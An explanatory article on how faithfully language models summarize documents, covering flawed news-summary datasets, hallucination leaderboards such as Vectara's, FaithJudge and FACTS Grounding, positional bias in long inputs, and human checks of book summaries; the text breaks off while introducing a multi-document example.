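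Stronger models made fewer errors on CNN/DailyMail, but they still made some. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 23% of the summaries by BERTSum, which builds on BERT, and 27% of those by BART, another pretrained model. Those figures include wrong pronouns, faulty links between sentences and bad grammar. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) reused the 250 articles that BART had summarized and kept only the error types that could be hallucinations. After correcting the labels where their copy of BART gave slightly different outputs, they found hallucinated words in 9.2% of summaries and 3.5% of sentences. Those rates are much lower than on XSum, but the errors occurred even though the references in CNN/DailyMail are mostly sound.

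### Models that did not learn from these references

A different kind of training was already under way in 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* described a model that learned from people's choices between summaries instead of imitating references. On CNN/DailyMail articles, people preferred its summaries to the untuned model's by 91% to 9%. By 2022, OpenAI was offering versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions on many tasks, including summarization. As far as outside researchers knew, the training data did not include XSum or CNN/DailyMail. Users could simply ask these models for a one-sentence summary.

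*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, then the leading system trained on the two datasets, and T0, a general model whose training had included them. The study used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, too recent to be in either dataset. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO's.

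On the BBC articles, readers chose BRIO's summary as the worst 56% of the time, often because it contained misleading or incorrect information. The comparison was somewhat unfair to BRIO, which had been trained on articles without their first sentence. On complete articles, it produced junk, such as a photo credit, about 30% of the time. Where no better candidate was available, the researchers removed the first sentence, which brought back the problem of missing facts. The ranking by ROUGE was the opposite. On the older XSum articles, BRIO scored 49.7 on ROUGE-1 and GPT-3 scored 28.8.

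*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) measured faithfulness directly, which is different from measuring preference. For 100 articles from each dataset, three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful. The table gives the average, where 1 means that every judgment was "faithful". Pegasus is another system trained on the references, and Instruct Davinci is the instruction-trained version of GPT-3.

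| Summary | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Pegasus | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| BRIO | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 without instruction training | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instruct Davinci, shown five references as examples | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the references cause the additions, because only the model's prompt changed. Adding five XSum references lowered its score from 0.97 to 0.77, while adding five CNN/DailyMail references made almost no difference, so including examples did not by itself cause the drop.

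Size mattered less than instruction training. Curie, a much smaller model with instruction training, scored 0.96 on XSum, well above the largest GPT-3 without it. Part of the improvement came from staying closer to the source's wording. Zhang and colleagues found that Instruct Davinci paraphrased much less than freelance writers did, and GPT-3 also used fewer new words than BRIO on the BBC articles.

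*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) drew on results like these to claim that summaries by large language models were more factual than human references. That conclusion depends on who wrote the references and why. Journalists wrote XSum's references as introductions to their articles. When Zhang and colleagues paid freelancers to write proper summaries, annotators rated those summaries about equal to Instruct Davinci's overall.

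In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the human reference summaries in five other datasets, one of them a collection of news on shared topics. Annotators rated the human summaries more faithful, and the gap widened when the researchers commissioned new human summaries. Liu and colleagues also note that checking a summary only against its source penalizes human writers for adding correct background. But when they ran such checks automatically, the human references scored below the models' average in only one dataset, which consisted of popular science rather than news.

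Some general models still hallucinate often on XSum articles. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports rates of 34.9% for Llama-2-7B, 32.3% for Llama-2-13B and 28.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. These rates are less than half those of the 2020 systems, but different people labelled the two sets of summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### What the datasets are still good for

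XSum is still useful for studying how bad training targets affect a model, because researchers know what is wrong with the targets and have measured how often the problems occur. Both datasets also supply articles and labelled summaries for testing hallucination detectors. But a detector that does well on errors from 2020 models may miss those of newer models, which are rarer and less obvious than a wrong first name.

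XSum and CNN/DailyMail are poor tests of which model summarizes best. On XSum, Zhang and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.27) between a system's faithfulness and its ROUGE-L score, which rewards matching word order. The score still has some value on CNN/DailyMail, where its correlation was 0.54 with faithfulness and 0.72 with relevance. Liu and colleagues add that both datasets are probably in the training data of many current models. Researchers continue to use them. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, lists a method from the same year for reducing hallucination, which its developers tested on both datasets with ROUGE-L. On XSum, a method that removed unsupported details could lower that score.

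## How often do current models distort a document they have been given?

Three public rankings measure how faithfully models handle a single document, and their figures differ widely. In November 2025, the best model on Vectara's leaderboard put unsupported content into about 3% of its summaries, while several better-known models exceeded 10%. On FACTS Grounding, a stricter test with longer answers, the leading model of March 2026 failed about a quarter of the tasks. Most rates on the third ranking, FaithJudge, fall between 6% and 21%. All three score each output as a whole, so one unsupported statement fails a summary or an answer. The figures date from December 2024 to March 2026, before the strongest models of late 2026 came out.

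### Summaries of single articles

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, has ranked models since 2023. It gives every model the same articles and the same prompt, which asks for a concise, factual summary and forbids both inference and outside knowledge. The prompt also limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it can't summarize the text.

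Vectara scores the summaries with its own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier that compares a summary with its article and returns a number between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries below that cut-off. A score of 0.49 therefore counts the same as a score of 0.02, and the rate does not measure how many errors a summary contains or how serious they are.

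Refusals do not count toward the hallucination rate. Vectara reports them through a separate answer rate, the percentage of articles that the model summarized. A model that declined every difficult article could have a very low hallucination rate, but its answer rate would drop.

Until late 2025 the test had 1,000 articles, most of them short. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer, which leaves little to summarize. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8%. By then the leading models had such similar rates that the ranking no longer separated them well.

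In November 2025, Vectara switched to a set of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering ten subjects that include law, medicine, finance and sports. It classed 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a news feature about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a passage from a technical manual on how the voltages on a device's pins determine its startup order.

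At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, all had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%.

Rates were much higher than on the old test, but Vectara had also changed the articles and the prompt, and had moved from the open version of HHEM to its commercial one. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and the increase doesn't mean that models had become less faithful.

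Vectara also sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length. This may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which are more likely to contain at least one error. Under the 20% limit, a summary can be at most 100 words for a 500-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article. Rates were also consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they varied by subject in a broadly similar way across models.

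Vectara has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells access to HHEM and to a program that corrects hallucinations, and it advertised both at the end of the post announcing the new ranking. The figures may still be right, but they depend entirely on HHEM, and the post gives no accuracy figure for the commercial version.

### A judge with human-marked examples

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom have worked at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM on four sets of human-labeled summaries. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% when it scored whole summaries. GPT-4o reached 77.4% with the best prompt they tried.

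Their alternative, FaithJudge, works only on documents for which people have already marked the errors in several models' outputs. The prompt for the judge, here o3-mini-high, contains the new output and those earlier ones, with the phrases that people marked, the labels they gave and the relevant passages of the article. This shows the judge where other models made errors on the same article. In tests, it caught more hallucinated summaries as the number of examples grew, with only slightly more false alarms. It still missed some, and it flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than the annotators had.

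The ranking uses 511 tasks, of which 72 are difficult passages from *FaithBench* and 439 come from RAGTruth, a collection of machine responses with human error labels. The RAGTruth tasks are summarizing articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one earlier model had made an error, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary documents. A response that fails to do the task at all also counts as hallucinated. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated responses for seven of the twelve models in the paper.

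| Model | *FaithBench* summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Answers to questions | Business descriptions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| o3-mini-high | 34.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
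| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 22.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 51.3 | 28.4 |

The choice of documents matters as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o hallucinated in 40% of its summaries of the *FaithBench* passages and 10% of its summaries of the RAGTruth articles. Many of the differences between models are also too small to separate from sampling error. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, ranked ahead of the much newer GPT-4o by five responses. With 511 tasks, the sampling error for a rate near 15% is about three percentage points either way, so the order of the models in the middle of the ranking could easily change.

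In a later version, shown on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate at 6.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7% and DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 9.8%. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest rate of the twelve models shown, at 20.7%.

To compare FaithJudge with HHEM, Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in *FaithBench* by human labels, counting every type of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed six relative to the human ranking, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard, which then used the old articles, reversed 16. A random ranking would reverse about 22. The comparison favors FaithJudge, though, because it judged the same passages that the annotators had labelled, with some of their labels in its prompt. The leaderboard ranked the models on a larger and mostly different set of articles.

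Tamber and colleagues also had three judges score the same responses by three models. Of the 511 responses by o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 (6%) as containing hallucinations, o3-mini-high itself flagged 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The judges agreed more closely on the order of the models. All three, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, and they disagreed only about which of the other two came first. No judge showed signs of favoring its own responses.

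### Answers to requests about a document

A summary that says very little can score well on faithfulness. Researchers at Google designed FACTS Grounding to prevent this, and they also included tasks other than summarizing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* describes 1,719 tasks, each combining a document, a request that a person wrote about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. In one task, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and how they might affect current window cleaners. The researchers excluded requests that require mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge. They published 860 tasks and kept the other 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

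Each response has to pass two checks. In the first, language models judge whether it is eligible, meaning that it properly addresses the request. For example, a user might ask for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report, and the model might answer that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The answer doesn't contradict the report, but it fails because it is too vague to help.

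The second check is for grounding. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response, and the score was the average of their results. The researchers used judges from three companies because models tend to rate their own outputs too favorably.

These judges were lenient. The researchers compared them with human labels on about 400 responses and chose the best prompt for each judge. Even then, GPT-4o passed 32% of the responses that people had labelled as ungrounded, Claude passed 45% and Gemini passed 56%. They also failed between 5% and 17% of the grounded ones. On average, the judges passed about 89% of grounded responses and 45% of ungrounded ones. If $g$ is the true share of grounded responses, the expected score, before any deduction for ineligible responses, is

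$$0.89g + 0.45(1-g) = 0.45 + 0.44g.$$

A true difference of ten percentage points between two models would then show up as only about four. The first version therefore made models look more faithful and more alike than they were.

At the launch in December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A year later the researchers introduced a second version with new judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores, most with a margin of error of about two points:

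| Developer | Responses that passed, December 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2; Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9; Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 69.6; GPT-5 mini 58.3; GPT-5.1 50.0; GPT-4.1 45.6; o3 36.2; o4-mini 29.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 62.1; Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) 61.8; Claude Sonnet 4 56.1; Claude Opus 4.1 54.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 54.7; Grok 4 Fast 43.1 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the public ranking with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

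The top score fell between the two versions mainly because the judges changed. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects scores from the first version, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the new judges, those models scored about 14 and 15 points lower.

When a model scores 74%, some of the other 26% of its answers failed for not addressing the request rather than for containing hallucinations. This could matter a great deal for the lowest-scoring models, such as o4-mini, because the combined score doesn't separate evasive answers from unsupported ones. Google also has an interest in the outcome, and its own models led at both launches, though an OpenAI model has since overtaken them.

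In closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience, the model answers from memory, so these tests don't measure how faithfully it uses a given document. Artificial Analysis (2025) found much lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience for Claude 4.5 Haiku than for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both of those models outscored every Claude model on FACTS Grounding.

### Are larger, newer or reasoning models less faithful?

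A light, cheap model ranked first in the launch results of Vectara's new test, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok-4 did badly. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These results seem to show that the most capable models distort documents most, but size, age and reasoning are separate properties, and the other two rankings show a different pattern for each.

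Size does not seem to make models less faithful. Developers rarely publish model sizes, but several sell a larger and a smaller version of the same generation. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5 mini, and Grok 4 scored 12 points higher than Grok 4 Fast. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were level. On FaithJudge, Llama 3.3 70B did much better overall than Llama 3.1 8B, but nearly three quarters of the difference came from the business descriptions, and the two hallucinated equally often on the *FaithBench* passages. Even on Vectara's test, large models such as Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2 were close to the top.

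Newer models aren't consistently better or worse than older ones, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's scores on FACTS Grounding rose from 45.6% for GPT-4.1 to 69.6% for GPT-5, fell to 50.0% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 76.2% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus improved by seven points between versions 4.1 and 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, a drop larger than the margin of error.

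The evidence on reasoning is less clear. Reasoning models took the first three places on the later FaithJudge ranking. On FACTS Grounding, o3 and o4-mini came last, below GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also reason and were among the best. The case against reasoning therefore rests mostly on Vectara's test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was at 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%. That gap is large enough to justify checking whether something other than faithfulness could have produced it.

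Summary length is one candidate. Suppose that both models make errors at the same rate per sentence, and that errors are independent. With $n_1$ sentences in Flash-Lite's summaries and $n_2$ in Gemini 3 Pro's, the formula for summaries of different lengths gives

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \frac{\ln(1-0.136)}{\ln(1-0.033)} \approx 4.4.$$

Summary length could explain the whole gap only if Gemini 3 Pro wrote more than four times as many sentences about the same articles. A difference that large would be obvious in the average summary lengths Vectara publishes for each model, but a smaller one could still explain part of the gap.

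Refusals can't explain the gap either. Vectara's chart of the leading models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time. Even if Flash-Lite had refused 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated on all of them, answering them would have raised its rate only to 8.1%, still below the 10% that the well-known reasoning models exceeded.

The most serious doubt is whether HHEM judges the summaries correctly. It flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so its false-alarm rate cannot be high for every model. But the rate may be higher for some models than for others. For example, HHEM may wrongly flag sentences that combine facts from different paragraphs or draw a conclusion that the article only implies. It may also miss more of the errors in summaries that stay close to the article's wording. People would have to read a sample of both models' summaries to settle how much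 of the gap is real.

The tasks also differ. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a short summary that repeats a few safe facts does well. On FACTS Grounding, such an answer fails if it doesn't meet the request. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the top on FACTS Grounding but had error rates above 10% on Vectara's test. This could happen if they write fuller answers and make some more errors as a result.

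None of these results compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. On Vectara's test, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 10% while DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the lead, but the two differ in more than reasoning. Such rankings can show that some reasoning models did badly on a particular test, but to find out whether reasoning was the cause, researchers would have to change only that setting and keep the documents, prompt and summary length the same.

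## What changes when the source is very long?

A novel or a public inquiry report can run to 100,000 words or more. Models on Vectara's leaderboard hallucinated more on longer articles, but the longest articles had 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of a typical novel. With longer sources, a model may summarize one part of the text less faithfully than another, and errors may be more common near the end of a long summary. These summaries are also much harder to check, so there is less evidence about them than about summaries of news.

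### Whole text or pieces

The simplest method is to put the whole text in the prompt, which works only if the text fits in the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can process at once. *The Count of Monte Cristo* has close to half a million words, or nearly 600,000 tokens, according to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026). That fits in the million-token windows of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but many other models have windows of 128,000 tokens or fewer.

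The alternative is hierarchical merging, which Ou and Lapata (2025) describe in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. Software cuts the text into fixed-length pieces, and a model summarizes each one. The software then joins neighboring summaries up to a length limit, the model summarizes the joined text, and the process repeats until one summary is left.

After the first step, the model works only from summaries, so it can't recover anything they lost or correct anything they got wrong. Take an invented inquiry into a warehouse fire:

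1. Page 40 of the report: "One inspector thought that a contractor might have disconnected the alarm."
2. Summary of that piece: "A contractor might have disconnected the alarm."
3. First merge: "A contractor disconnected the alarm."
4. Final summary: "The inquiry found that a contractor had disconnected the alarm."

The first summary leaves out who was speaking, and the first merge drops "might". The last step then looks reasonable, because its input comes from the inquiry's report and states the disconnection as a fact. If page 210 says that later tests found the alarm connected, but the summary of that piece leaves out the tests, the later steps contain nothing that contradicts the error.

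Ou and Lapata split the text into pieces of 8,000 tokens, so a novel of average length in their collection, 133,000 tokens, makes 17 pieces. If each summary has about 1,000 tokens, eight fit into one merge, and merging reduces the 17 summaries to three and then to one. The model therefore writes each surviving claim three times. If each writing has a probability $q$ of distorting the claim, the claim reaches the final summary intact with probability $(1-q)^3$, and an error rate of 2% per step becomes about 6%.

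To reduce such errors, Ou and Lapata gave the model passages from the source along with the summaries at each merge. They checked by hand the claims in several summaries of one novel, all written by Llama 3.1 70B. When the passages were sentences picked from the source by a separate program, 73% of claims were correct, compared with 59% for merging summaries alone and 60% for a single prompt containing as much of the novel as the context window allowed. The 73% and 59% figures are consistent with only 22 claims in each summary, in which case the difference would be three claims. When the passages replaced the intermediate summaries, only 49% of claims were correct, and the resulting summaries tended to dwell on side matters such as casual dialogue.

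### The middle of the source

Researchers who tested models on question answering found that accuracy was often highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the prompt, a pattern they call "lost in the middle". In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested whether the faithfulness of summaries follows the same U-shaped curve. They used six datasets of scientific papers, news articles and other documents, and treated the sections of a paper as separate documents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models summarized five of the datasets. For the sixth, SummHay, which has 100 documents per summary, the researchers reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

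Wan and colleagues used a classifier called MiniCheck to score each summary sentence against every document, and kept only the sentence's highest score so that a summary would not be penalized for skipping a document. They treated the highest-scoring document as the one the sentence was about.

On four collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last, but there were substantial exceptions. Mixtral mainly favored the beginning, and on DiverseSumm, a set of news articles, the curve of faithfulness by document position was closer to a straight line. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini did better on them.

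In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues placed the documents most similar to the reference summary at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. The table gives the faithfulness scores in percent.

| Collection | Average source length (words) | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 800 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
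| PubMed papers | 2,900 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 4,900 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| arXiv papers | 5,800 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay | 88,000 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections, and for the scientific papers it was the best by a small margin. Only SummHay has book-length sources, and its results were far better when the important documents came at the end than when they came anywhere else.

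LLM judges are also sensitive to document order. With all the documents in its prompt, a GPT-4o judge had an average balanced accuracy of 64% against human labels. Reordering the documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points on MultiNews, even though the original order was random. The direction of the change varied, and on PubMed every reordering made the judge more accurate. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This method doesn't depend on order, and it reached 63% with either GPT-4o or MiniCheck. MiniCheck also produced the U-shaped curves, so its 63% accuracy is a reason to treat them with caution.

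The simplest remedy, telling GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents, worked best. It helped moderately, though not always in the place named. On PubMed, for example, GPT-4o summarized the middle sections most faithfully when told to focus on the top. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating both did worse than the ordinary prompt on every collection. In incremental updating, the model revises one running summary as each document arrives, and it tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to switch to the last one. Most of these sources fit easily into the context window, so merging probably added chances for error without solving any problem.

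### Have longer context windows flattened the curve?

In question answering, the effect of position is now small for large models, though earlier work found drops of more than 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, 2.1 points is about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. Most models were still slightly more accurate when the document was near the start or end than in the middle, and this difference shrank for two DeepSeek models when they reasoned before answering.

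Finding one answer is a narrower task than summarizing, which has to draw on the whole source. The recent evidence on summaries is indirect. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that changing which news article came first made little difference to open models' summaries, typically shifting ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02. However, ROUGE-1 measures shared words, not faithfulness.

A larger window may also move the weak spot instead of removing it. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) hid short relevant texts in filler and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's window. The dip in accuracy for text in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, only text near the end kept its advantage, so accuracy depended on how close the relevant text was to the end. This fits the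 SummHay result, because 88,000 words fill roughly 90% of GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens.

If the pattern holds for summaries, a model with a 128,000-token window would handle the beginning of a 100,000-token report worst, while a model with a million-token window would handle the middle worst. The prediction for the million-token window is an extrapolation, since Veseli and colleagues tested open models with windows of at most 128,000 tokens.

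Researchers disagree about what causes the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it mathematically from the architecture of an untrained model. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, which over many layers gives the start of the prompt a large influence, while the last token has a direct path to the output. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the curve to training data in which some tasks require recalling distant text and others recent text. Both could be right, because Chowdhury describes only the model's starting point and does not argue that training can't overcome it.

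### The end of a long summary

Faithfulness also varies with position in the output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models for summaries up to 30% as long as the source, or as many as 2,000 words for a source of 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used an entailment classifier to score the facts in each part from 0 to 1.

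For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, the average scores from the first part to the last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also did worst near the end, and the drop was larger in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral 7B showed little or no drop at most source lengths. Llama showed the same decline on scientific papers and government reports.

One possible cause is that late sentences cover less important material, which might be harder to summarize. But Yang and colleagues found that human-written news summaries became less faithful in the middle and recovered by the end. They also found that as summaries grew longer, most of the models, though not Mistral, paid more attention to the text they had already generated. That would explain why one early mistake leads to others, but it is a correlation in a few small models.

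The scoring method may exaggerate the drop. The classifier compared each fact with one source sentence at a time, so it may have given low scores to correct closing sentences that draw on many source sentences. The human summaries are a weak control for this because they were news highlights, which rarely end with a conclusion.

Summarizing the source in pieces and merging the summaries reduced the drop. With 7,000-token sources, the last part of Llama's summaries scored 10.3 points below the average of the first four parts, and merging cut the difference to 2.0 points. Wan and colleagues found that merging made summaries worse, but their summaries were much shorter, mostly around 200 words. Merging may therefore be worth the extra rewriting steps when the summary has to be long.

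### Readers who knew the books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large human check of book summaries. The researchers hired 14 readers who had already read recent novels for pleasure, to avoid paying people to read whole books. The 26 books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim and gave reasons and quotations where they could. The table gives the percentage of claims in each class.

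| Model | Size of pieces (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

Larger pieces did not guarantee better summaries. GPT-4 with pieces of about 2,000 tokens did as well as GPT-4 Turbo with pieces of 100,000, though the models differ in other ways. Even if each claim had a 91% chance of being faithful, a summary with 23 claims, the average for Claude 3 Opus, would have only about an 11% chance of containing no errors, assuming errors were independent. Across all five models, only five of the 130 summaries had every claim rated faithful.

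Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misreported an event. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Another summary describes a "brief affair" between two characters who are married. Wrong causes and false general statements about the book each made up 11%.

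Readers also complained of missing material in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book, which resembles the bias toward late text that Veseli and colleagues measured. Some models also confused characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedications at the back.

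Fu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 25 classics, but measured completeness instead of faithfulness. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from the full text and five from memory, given only the title and author. LLM judges then decided which summary in each pair was more complete. The summaries written from the full text won for most books. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, however, Gemini's summaries from memory won nearly every comparison, partly because some of its summaries of the full *Divine Comedy* were unfinished. The judges saw only the two summaries, so an invented episode could have counted as extra detail. Fu and colleagues do show that a model can write a good summary of a classic without using the text in its prompt, which is why faithfulness tests need unfamiliar books.

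### Why a book is hard to check

A reader can usually check a claim about a news story against one or two sentences, but half of the unfaithful claims about books in *FABLES* required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character named Patricia confronts another named June, but a reader objected that she never does. No single passage shows that, so only someone who knows the whole book can be sure. Other claims concerned themes or structure, such as whether the story is told in order. One reader remarked that the right quotation for such a claim would be the whole book. Checking a book's five summaries took about 11 hours, even for people who had already read the book.

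Automatic judges have the same difficulty. On seven of the books, Kim and colleagues tested judges on 723 claims, 69 of which readers had labelled unfaithful. Given the entire book, Claude 3 Opus scored an F1 of only 0.58 out of 1 at finding the unfaithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.25 with five retrieved passages. It did little better with the quotations that readers had picked as evidence, scoring 0.26, because short extracts often lacked the context needed to judge the claim.

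Automatic scores can rank methods in the wrong order. In Ou and Lapata's experiment with novels, a classifier called AlignScore gave 59.7 to the method that replaced summaries with source passages and 58.5 to the one that used both. In a check by hand, 49% of claims were correct with the first method and 73% with the second.

Newer judges do better but still make many mistakes. *LongNovel* (2026) tests them on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of which contain errors. Some errors arose naturally, and the researchers had models insert others into human-written summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

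| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did at least as well on 100,000 tokens as on 16,000, so length alone does not make a good judge less accurate. GPT-5.2 appeared to get worse, but this could be chance because the two longest settings had only 100 summaries each. Typical mistakes were not recognizing that a series of actions or lines of dialogue supported a general description, and flagging a harmless change of wording as an error.

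Checking a summary in small parts doesn't reliably help either. In one experiment, software matched each part with a passage from the novel, and the summary passed only if every part did. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 51%, close to guessing. Each additional verdict is another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts would pass only 36% of fully faithful summaries with 20 parts.

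## What goes wrong when several documents are summarized together?

A summary of several documents can be wrong even if every part of it has a source. The model has to keep track of who said what, notice when two documents mean different people, and report disagreements instead of blending them. Take three invented documents about a bridge:

- Local newspaper: "Engineer Anna Weber inspected Mill Bridge and found cracks in two supports. She says it is unsafe and should close."
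- Council statement: "Councillor Paul Weber said that Mill Bridge is safe for cars."
- Traders' newsletter: "Closing Mill Bridge would ruin local shops, our chairman warns."

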